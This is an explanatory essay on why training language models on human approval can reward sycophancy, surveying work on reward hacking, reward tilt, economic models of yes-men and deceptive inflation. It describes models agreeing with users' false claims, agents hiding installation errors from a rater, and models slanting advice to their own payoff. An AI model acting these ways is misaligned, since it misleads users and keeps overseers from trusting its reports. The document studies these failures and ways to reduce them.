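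Hackability also doesn't guarantee that optimising approval will reduce truth. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised imperfect rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, for a total of 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, although almost all the pairs of rewards must have been hackable. The researchers chose the rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in chatbots.

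Karwowski and colleagues measure disagreement between two objectives by the angle between the directions in which each rises fastest. Two objectives rank all policies the same way only if this angle is zero. They found that a smaller angle makes a fall in the true reward less likely. But two objectives can have the same maximum even when the angle is large. In the modified example, the angle is about 112 degrees, so the change that raises one objective fastest lowers the other, yet the same reply is best on both.

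### Is hackability too strict a test?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts every pair of policies that the two objectives rank in opposite orders, including policies that training would hardly ever produce, and it treats a very small disagreement the same as a disastrous one.

In response, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hackability by comparing the trained model with the base policy it started from. The reward used in training, called the proxy, must have a positive correlation r with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour. This rules out proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Such a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

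By this definition, ratings are not a reasonable proxy for truth on the teacher's prompt alone. Under the 30-40-30 base model, the original ratings have a correlation of −0.72 with truth. The correlation is still −0.30 with the modified ratings, even though the highest-rated reply is true. So the correlation requirement excludes a case in which maximising approval would always produce a true reply.

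Developers train on many prompts at once, which can make the correlation positive. Suppose 10% of prompts are like the teacher's, with the original ratings. The other 90% are ordinary questions, on which a correct answer gets 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The policy with the highest approval answers every ordinary question correctly and agrees with every teacher, so its truth score is 0.9. Whether this is an improvement depends on the base model:

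| | Base model right on 80% of ordinary questions | Base model right on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ratings and truth | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Truth score of the base model | 0.79 | 0.925 |
| Truth score at the highest approval | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hackable according to Laidlaw and colleagues | No | Yes |

The ratings are the same in both columns, but they are hackable only with the better base model, which has less to gain on ordinary questions. The weaker model gains more on those questions than it loses on the teachers' prompts, where truth falls from 0.7 to 0. In both cases, maximising approval conflicts with maximising truth. Hackability measures whether maximising approval is worse overall than doing nothing, but a good overall result can hide complete sycophancy on some prompts.

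The correlation also limits how much truth a policy can lose. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a first bound of this kind, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived one from the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. Let z be the rise in average approval, in standard deviations of the ratings under the base model, and let σ_T be the standard deviation of truth under the base model. Then

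$$\frac{T(\pi) - T(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_T} \;\ge\; r z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}$$

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base model, and it grows quickly when the new policy often gives replies that the base model rarely gives. For the most approved policy in the example, the bound guarantees that truth rises by at least 0.10 with the weaker base model and falls by at most 0.03 with the better one. The actual rise is 0.11 and the actual fall is 0.025. The bound does not apply if the new policy gives replies that the base model never gives, because the correlation doesn't reflect those replies.

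Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their definition on RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base model's true reward was 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward to 9.16, so the proxy was hackable in their sense. At the best penalty strengths, the true reward rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The difference between the two was smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. Both rewards were models of human preference, so a higher true reward does not necessarily mean that the replies were more truthful.

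## How optimising a learned reward changes agreement with false claims

The frontier shows which combinations of approval and truth are possible, but not which one training will produce. That depends on the base model training starts from and the learned reward it optimises. Shapira and colleagues (ICML 2026) derived the conditions under which this process makes a model agree more often with users' false claims, and traced those conditions to the comparisons raters make.

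### How training reweights the base model

The analysis assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. As before, the optimal policy π_β multiplies each reply's probability under the base model by e^(βr) and divides by Z, the base model's average of e^(βr).

Suppose the base model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its replies and corrects it in 80%. Each agreeing reply earns a reward of 1, each correction earns 0, and the optimisation strength, β, is 1. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by e (about 2.718), raising it from 0.2 to 0.544, while the weight of correction stays at 0.8. The trained model therefore agrees in 0.544/(0.544 + 0.8), or about 40%, of its replies. Stronger optimisation raises agreement further, to 65% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3.

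Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the change for any reward. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the claim and 0 if it corrects it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if agreeing replies tend to have larger multipliers than corrections. In the example it is 0.275, and dividing by 1.344 gives the increase of 0.205. If the covariance is negative, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. The proof starts from the new rate of agreement, which is the base model's average of A·e^(βr) divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate and putting both terms over Z leaves the covariance in the numerator.

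The formula becomes more concrete if we split the replies into two groups. Let p be the base model's rate of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average multipliers of agreeing replies and of corrections. The change is then

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. In the example, it changes the odds from 1:4 to 2.718:4.

Training only multiplies existing probabilities, so no reward can introduce a reply that the base model never gives. If the base model never agrees, p stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues add that a base model which is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, "effectively eliminates the amplification effect". This is true for weak optimisation but not for strong optimisation, because a large multiplier can make up for a small p. The table uses the same rewards as the example and varies only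 the base model and β.

| Base model agrees | After training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | over 99% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% | over 99% |

Language models usually give even very unlikely replies a nonzero probability, so in practice they can approach the case in the first row but not reach it.

### Weak and strong optimisation

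The multipliers are awkward to measure, so Shapira and colleagues also look for a condition on the rewards themselves. The reward tilt is the average reward of the base model's agreeing replies minus that of its corrections. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

$$\beta\, p\,(1-p) \times \text{reward tilt}$$

In the example, the tilt is 1. At β = 0.1 the approximation predicts an increase of 1.6 percentage points, and the exact increase is 1.65.

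Theorem 2 extends this to many prompts. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average, training always increases average sycophancy up to some level of optimisation. The theorem does not specify that level, and beyond it the effect can reverse. The factor p(1 − p) gives the most weight to prompts on which the base model is about equally likely to agree or disagree.

A reversal can happen because the exponential gives more and more weight to the very highest rewards as β grows. Suppose agreement always earns 1, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and the other 1% are so good that they earn 5. The tilt is 0.95 in favour of agreement, but strong optimisation finds the rare excellent corrections. If we exchange the two groups, so that a few agreeing replies are exceptionally appealing, the tilt favours correction and strong optimisation favours agreement:

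| | Base model | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate with rare excellent corrections | 20% | 27% | 22% | 1% |
| Agreement rate with rare excellent agreement | 20% | 14% | 19% | 88% |

The second row is more worrying because a developer who measured the tilt, or trained lightly and checked the result, would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's replies that score no higher than y. Theorem 3 states that choosing the best of N replies changes the rate of agreement by

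$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

This result describes the procedure exactly if no two replies tie for the highest score. The procedure depends only on how the replies rank, whereas RLHF also depends on how much their scores differ. If every agreeing reply scores even slightly above every correction, a base model that agrees 20% of the time will agree 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with sixteen.

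### How comparisons create a tilt

Shapira and colleagues show that the tilt depends on how raters judge mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. For the Bradley-Terry model, their bias statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right]$$

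Here y₁ is a random agreeing reply from the base model and y₀ is a random correction. If raters choose the agreeing reply 73% of the time for every mixed pair, then B is 1, so the example above corresponds to a fairly strong preference for agreement.

By Theorem 4, the tilt is positive exactly when B is positive, provided that some set of scores can reproduce all the raters' preferences. The proof shows that the two are equal. For each pair, the fitting error is lowest when the predicted probability of a win matches the true one, so if some scores achieve this for every pair, the best-fitting scores must do so too. The difference between two replies' scores is then the log-odds that one beats the other. Averaging the score differences over mixed pairs gives the tilt, and averaging the log-odds over the same pairs gives B.

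B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse the claim so crudely that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09 because heavy losses count for more in log-odds than narrow wins. Weakly optimising this reward would therefore reduce sycophancy.

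Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority short of 100%, but their construction becomes unrealistic when the majority is large. If agreement won 90% of mixed pairs, the crude replies would have to lose about ten billion billion comparisons for each one they won. The exception therefore matters mainly when the majority is small.

Real preferences may not fit any set of scores. In one counterexample with two agreeing replies and two corrections, three of the four replies form a cycle, which no scores can reproduce. The agreeing reply b beats the correction d 98% of the time, d beats the correction c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. In this example B is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward has a tilt of −0.07.

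Theorem 5 limits how far the two can come apart. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting the outcome of mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

$$\text{reward tilt} \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the tilt is at least B − 0.22. If the probabilities can be as extreme as 1% and 99%, the same average error lowers the bound to B − 2, which is of little use.

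The bias favours whatever the user believes, not one side of a debate. B can be positive both for users who think a policy failed and for users who think it worked, so a developer cannot remove the bias just by collecting prompts from both sides.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have this bias. Raters may find agreement more supportive even when they know the claim is false, or they may share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. The researchers conjecture this but have not tested it.

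### Measuring the tilt

To find out how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's opinion to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others the user objects to the model's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

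The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of them. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the tilt predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to replies from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a positive tilt and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of the same model that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original. This is weaker evidence, because Shapira and colleagues used public releases of both versions rather than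 training the model against the rewards they measured.

The main weakness is how the researchers produced the 128 replies. They gave the model a hidden instruction either to support the user's position without ever correcting it or to put factual accuracy first. These instructions may also have changed the style, making the agreeing replies more encouraging or assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The 30–40% figure may therefore partly reflect a preference for that style. The best-of-N experiment offers some reassurance, because the tilt measured on the instructed replies predicted the direction of change in replies that the other model gave without such instructions.

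It is also unclear whether every prompt contained a false claim. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour.

Newer reward models can also be biased towards agreement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking, and found sycophancy.

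### A penalty that stops the increase

Collecting unbiased comparisons may be impossible, so Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to training that prevents sycophancy from rising. They consider all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the base model does, and choose the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result in KL divergence. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one such policy. Developers would obtain it by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply:

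$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with a base rate of 20%, m₁/m₀ is e and β is 1, so λ is 1. Agreement then earns a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as correction, and the trained model still agrees 20% of the time. The penalty cancels the whole effect of training here because the reward depended only on agreement.

The teacher's three replies show why the correction is called minimal. With the original scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 and β = 3, the penalty is 0.67:

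| Reply | Base model | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 30% | 76% | 30% |
| Courteous correction | 40% | 23% | 67% |
| Blunt correction | 30% | 1% | 3% |

The model still learns that people prefer courtesy to bluntness. The penalty changes how often the model agrees or corrects, but not the relative proportions among the responses that agree or among those that correct.

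This guarantee is modest because a model that started out sycophantic stays just as sycophantic. Developers need a larger penalty to reduce agreement below the base rate. In the 20% example, a penalty of 3 lowers agreement to about 3%.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical. Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls enough on others. Suppose the base model agrees 20% of the time on each of two prompts, with a tilt of 1 on the first and −1 on the second. At β = 1, a single penalty of about 0.3 keeps the average at 20%, but agreement rises to 34% on the first prompt and falls to 6% on the second.

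To apply the penalty, developers must also know which prompts contain a false claim, since penalising agreement everywhere would teach the model to contradict users who are right. They must then detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when a reply endorses a claim only through its framing or omissions. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

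In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote human replies to be more receptive, meaning more open and considerate towards the other person's view, without changing the conclusions. Existing measures of social sycophancy then rated the replies as more sycophantic. This mistake is particularly harmful because a detector that made it would penalise courteous corrections. In the teacher's case, if the detector treated each courteous correction as half an agreement, the penalty of 0.67 would leave agreement at 53% instead of 30%.

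Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction by training a model. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Their theory also assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these assumptions, which could change the size or even the direction of the effect.

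### Rewards with visible parts

A penalty is easier to apply if the reward already has separate parts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They turned it into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of a reply's scores on these criteria. They had three models rank replies according to the constitution, and fitted the initial weights to each model's rankings.

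The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to rankings from Google's Gemma 3 was positive, so the reward encouraged it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Developers could read the positive weight directly and change it, whereas with an ordinary reward model they would have had to run tests like those of Shapira and colleagues to discover the incentive.

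Gaebler and colleagues asked models to rate poems and mathematical solutions on a five-point scale after the user said they liked or disliked the work. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between ratings of liked and disliked work in all three models. The gap also shrank for written arguments, which had not appeared in training. It did not disappear, partly because the automatic scores for sycophancy were imprecise.

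Their detector compares a reply with new replies to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and scores how much the substance changes. It does not need to know which claims are false, which avoids one of the difficulties with Shapira and colleagues' penalty. However, it misses a model that would repeat the ten-percent myth regardless of the user's opinion.

Gaebler and colleagues also tried preventing undesirable behaviours from having positive weights, with similar results. This constraint rules out a direct reward for sycophancy, but the tilt can still be positive. Suppose sycophancy has a weight of −0.2 and warmth has a weight of 0.5. If agreeing replies score 0.6 higher on warmth than corrections, the tilt is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and weak optimisation still increases agreement. Developers therefore need to check the tilt as well as the individual weights.

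AI judges can have the same bias as human raters. Gemma's positive weight is therefore also relevant to Shapira and colleagues' view that their results support replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI judges. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested automated judges that emphasised or suppressed particular values. For every value tested, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a judge that emphasised the value led to more frequent inappropriate agreement than the same training with a judge that suppressed it. The experiment covered only one model and a selection of values.

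### Sycophancy from comparisons without a bias

Training on preferences can increase sycophancy even without biased comparisons. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often the open model OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Its developers had trained it with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of chosen and rejected replies to train the policy without fitting a separate reward model. The rate rose from 12% before this stage to 32% after it.

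The training pairs did not favour agreement. An AI judge found agreement in 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time.

The effect seems to come from which models wrote the replies. In about half the data, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen reply and a small one wrote every rejected reply. When users objected to a correct answer, the large model gave in 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. Training the student to prefer the large model's replies apparently also taught it to give in, even though hardly any training examples showed this. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected replies, the student's rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of such teacher models, the ratio of their sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well.

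This is compatible with Theorem 1, which holds for whatever reward the training implicitly uses. Theorem 4 is less likely to apply, because it assumes that the comparisons cover the prompt in question. In practice, a model has to generalise from other prompts, and it can acquire a bias that is not present in any of the comparisons.

The effect did not appear in every case. When the user named a specific wrong option, OLMo 3 already gave in about 97% of the time before this stage, and the rate did not rise. In Tülu 3, another open model whose pairs were constructed differently, the same method lowered sycophancy from 11% to 7%.

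### Sycophancy as a rational mistake

In Shapira and colleagues' theory, the optimum depends on the reward of every possible reply. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead models an agent that learns from experience and has a mistaken view of what people reward. The agent can agree with a false claim or correct it. People approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honest correction with probability p_H. The agent believes that p_S and p_H must add up to one, so it treats all evidence that people like agreement as evidence that they dislike correction.

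Suppose people approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that correction would get only 40%, so it continues to agree even though people prefer correction. An agent that always corrects infers that agreement would get 20%, so it continues to correct. An agent that does both infers that agreement is more popular only if it has agreed more than 75% of the time.

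If people disapprove of most replies, the agent can switch forever between agreeing with false claims and correcting them. For example, if people approve of 30% of agreements and 40% of corrections, whichever option the agent is using looks worse than the other.

Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable outcome if and only if approval of honesty (p_H) is above 0.5 and approval of agreement (p_S) is below 0.5. An agent with a correct picture needs only p_H > p_S. They conclude that rewarding honesty more than agreement may not be enough, and that approval of agreement must also be low in absolute terms.

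The experiments tested these predictions on six families of language models. In each run, a model made 50 choices and saw the results of its last ten. The models were reliably honest only in the predicted region. They often got stuck on one option when people approved of both, and switched frequently when people approved of neither.

These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that the models hold the mistaken belief. A model that repeated a choice after approval and changed it after disapproval would behave in much the same way. The experiments also used only prompts, with no training. In RLHF, the reward model scores agreement and correction separately, so approval of one need not count as disapproval of the other.

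Xu and colleagues call sycophancy and similar failures "structural necessities", but they assume that the agent has a mistaken picture. Their own comparison shows that these failures are not necessary for an agent with a correct one.

### A condition on ratings, not an impossibility

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with false claims if the reward favours such agreement. By the same formulas, training reduces it if the reward favours correction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, interprets the work as showing that the direction of the change depends on bias in the comparisons.

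The tilt can be positive even when the most approved reply is true, because it compares agreement with the average correction, whereas the frontier depends on the best-liked true reply. In the earlier variant of the teacher's case, courteous correction scores 1, agreement 0.5 and blunt correction −0.5, so the most popular reply is true. The tilt still favours agreement by 0.14, because the blunt replies lower the average for corrections. As β increases, agreement rises from 30% to 30.4%, then falls as courteous corrections come to dominate. The rise comes from the base model's many blunt replies and would not occur if the base model always corrected courteously when it disagreed.

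## When the rater cannot check the answer

Raters can reward false agreement even if they want only the truth. A rater who doesn't know whether a reply is correct has to judge it some other way, for example by whether it matches what she already believes. Economists studied this problem in firms and newspapers long before developers trained chatbots on ratings, and their models show when the problem disappears.

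### Paying for agreement with the judge

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers a firm that wants a worker to investigate something and report what he finds. The firm cannot observe the truth, so it compares his report with the manager's own imperfect information and pays him more when the two agree. This rewards effort, because a careful worker is more likely to reach the same conclusion as the manager. But if the worker has some idea of what the manager thinks, he can also earn more by moving his report towards her opinion. The manager gains nothing from this, since she already knows her own opinion.

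Suppose a product is equally likely to succeed or fail. An analyst's study is right 80% of the time, the manager's own judgement is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the analyst knows nothing about her view, he does best to report his finding, which matches her view 62% of the time. Now suppose he also hears a rumour about her view, and such rumours are right 90% of the time. His study points to success, but the rumour is that she expects failure. Given both, the product is still 67% likely to succeed, but there is an 85% chance that she expects failure, so he is more likely to earn the bonus for matching her view if he predicts failure. He does best to follow the rumour whatever his study finds, so the bonus no longer rewards him for doing the study.

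A prompt that states the user's opinion has the same effect as the rumour if the rater shares that opinion. In the example, the distortion disappears if rumours are accurate less than 62% of the time. It also disappears if the firm pays a fixed wage. Prendergast shows that firms may choose to do this to keep workers honest, though they then lose the extra effort that the bonus would have produced.

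Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that this sacrifice is unnecessary. They show that under an optimally designed contract, the worker both makes an effort and reports truthfully. In one simple scheme, the firm asks the analyst for both his finding and the rumour, calculates from them how likely the manager is to hold each view, and pays him based on how accurate that forecast is. Misreporting either one cannot improve the forecast, while a more careful study does. The analyst no longer has to choose between describing the product and guessing the manager's opinion, because he reports his finding and the rumour separately.

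### A reputation for being right

Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) explains why a newspaper might slant its reports towards what readers already believe, even if readers want accurate news and the newspaper has no political aims. Readers are unsure how reliable the newspaper is, and a report that contradicts their beliefs makes them think it is more likely to be unreliable. A newspaper that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to suppress surprising findings.

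Suppose a newspaper is either excellent and always right, or ordinary and right 80% of the time, and readers think the two are equally likely. Readers also think there is a 70% chance that a policy worked. If every newspaper reports what it finds, excellent ones report failure 30% of the time and ordinary ones 38% of the time. Readers therefore correctly infer a 53% chance that the newspaper is excellent after a report of success, and a 44% chance after a report of failure. An ordinary newspaper that finds evidence of failure is 63% sure that the policy failed, but reporting success would still be better for its reputation.

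The slant disappears if readers are likely enough to learn the truth later, because a false report would then expose the newspaper as ordinary. In this example, the newspaper does better by reporting honestly if readers find out the truth more than 38% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro also conclude that competition can reduce slant, since independent newspapers can reveal each other's errors. This suggests that flattery should be most rewarding for a chatbot on questions whose answers users never discover. The teacher with the ten-percent myth may give the talk, receive polite applause and still think the chatbot that praised the opening is the more reliable one.

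### Advisers who want a different outcome

In these two models, the worker and the newspaper care only about how the judge evaluates them. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk (1982), an adviser instead wants the listener to do something that isn't in the listener's interest. The adviser knows a number ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to ω, but the adviser wants the action to be ω + b, where b is the adviser's bias. The adviser's message doesn't directly affect either one's payoff, and the listener cannot verify it.

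If b is above zero, the adviser cannot credibly state the exact number, because a listener who believed such statements would give the adviser a reason to add b to every one. Vague messages can still be credible. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can truthfully say whether ω is below or above 0.26. The listener responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. When ω is exactly 0.26, the adviser wants an action of 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints. The adviser prefers the lower action when ω is below 0.26 and the higher action when ω is above it, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

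With a smaller bias, the adviser can credibly divide the scale into more intervals, each 4b longer than the one below it. The largest possible number is

$$N = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives seven intervals at a bias of 0.01 and two at 0.12. From a bias of 0.25 upwards, no message can convey anything. The exact truth is credible only if b is zero, which means that the adviser and the listener want the same thing.

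In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave the adviser's role to eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each prompt stated the bias, the adviser's payoff and ω. The researchers collected 39,569 messages. They measured how much the messages revealed about ω on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), leaving out one model that often ignored the required format.

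| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than a biased adviser can credibly reveal in theory, but their statements were not true. They typically reported ω plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their numbers were within 0.002 of ω + b. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover ω, but one who takes the number literally will do exactly what the adviser wants. Telling the models to be honest rather than to maximise their payoff barely changed how much they revealed.

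When the prompt also stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models could produce the strategic answer, perhaps from memory, but did not use it without the hint. This is weak evidence of honesty, because vagueness would not have helped the models in this test. The listener was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it could correct for a constant exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them.

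Even a small difference in goals can distort advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the listener about which project is best but ignores what the listener could gain by rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser recommends projects that look better, even if both would benefit more from another one. The distortion remains even under the best rules the listener can set without payments.

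### Raters who see only part of what happened

RLHF trains a model to get the rater's approval, so the yes-man model is the closer analogy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on ratings from people who see only part of what the model did. For example, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands to install software while the rater sees only a log. The rater forms a belief about what happened and rates the agent by the average value of the possibilities. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that contain no randomness, ordinary RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the rater, whatever its true value.

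Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4, a failure with a visible error message is worth −3, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −4, because nobody knows that anything needs fixing. Doing nothing is worth 0. The log is blank both after a hidden failure and when the agent does nothing. The rater thinks a blank log has a 25% chance of hiding a failure, so she values it at −1. These values are invented, but the situation is an example from Lang and colleagues.

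| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1 |

Training would produce an agent that hides its errors, although the rater dislikes hidden errors more than visible ones. To prevent this, she would have to think it at least 75% likely that a blank log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if the rater overestimates its performance by more on average and it also looks better to her overall.

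Ratings can also reward too much evidence. Suppose another installation always succeeds and is worth 4, but leaves a blank log. A rater who thinks it equally likely that the agent did nothing values the blank log at 2. If the agent prints a long log that proves its success, the rater can see that the installation worked, but having to read the log reduces the value to 3. Training therefore favours the long log, even though the quiet installation is worth more. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the rater's underestimation but has a lower true value than the reference policy. A chatbot that filled every correct answer with needless proof of its diligence would be similar.

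Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a best policy that RLHF rejects. The reason is an identity. Let J be a policy's true value, J_obs its value as it appears to the rater, and E⁺ and E⁻ the average amounts by which she overestimates and underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

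The chosen policy looks better than the best policy but is worth less. This is possible only if its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower. If its E⁺ is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and if its E⁻ is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot if we treat the facts as the part that the rater cannot see. A confident false answer and a confident true one can then look identical to the rater, in which case training doesn't favor the true one. Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing fits this description. But ratings based on partial information do no harm if the policy that looks best is also the best. Lang and colleagues also show that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, since she could then work out the average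 value of its behavior without seeing any particular result.

More realistically, developers could estimate what raters believe and take it into account when they fit the reward. In four small simulations, this led to the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never found it. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck. The fourth simulation, which failed, involved hidden errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Unless the rater sees more, the developer can learn only an average of the two cases' values from comparisons, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of what the rater believes.

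### Training on questions that people can answer

Developers could avoid uninformed ratings by training only on questions that raters can check, in the hope that the model will stay honest on harder ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines this plan. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a model learns to predict the labels. All her training labels are right, but some other code contains faults too subtle for her to find. The model could learn to say either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. Both rules get a perfect score in training, and they differ only on code that she would misjudge.

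The impossibility theorem states that if a training method selects models only by how well they do in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's opinion instead of reporting its own belief. This holds even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as she would make some elsewhere. The proof shows that both goals lead to the same best behaviour on the training questions.

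A related theorem covers raters who do make mistakes in training. If a model can predict these mistakes, it must repeat them to get the highest possible score, even where its own best estimate of the truth differs. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If each rater misjudges one answer in ten at random, raters are still most likely to approve the true answer. But if most raters believe the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, they are most likely to approve an answer that repeats it. The conflict between maximum approval and honesty is therefore provable in this case, but it depends on the raters' error.

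The first theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but doesn't establish how likely a dishonest model is. Its main assumption is that the training method favours neither honest nor dishonest models. Real training methods tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem doesn't establish which of these two they would find. It also covers only feedback based on a model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings. Both theorems assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. Dropping that assumption would probably make the problem harder.

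### Ratings after the consequences

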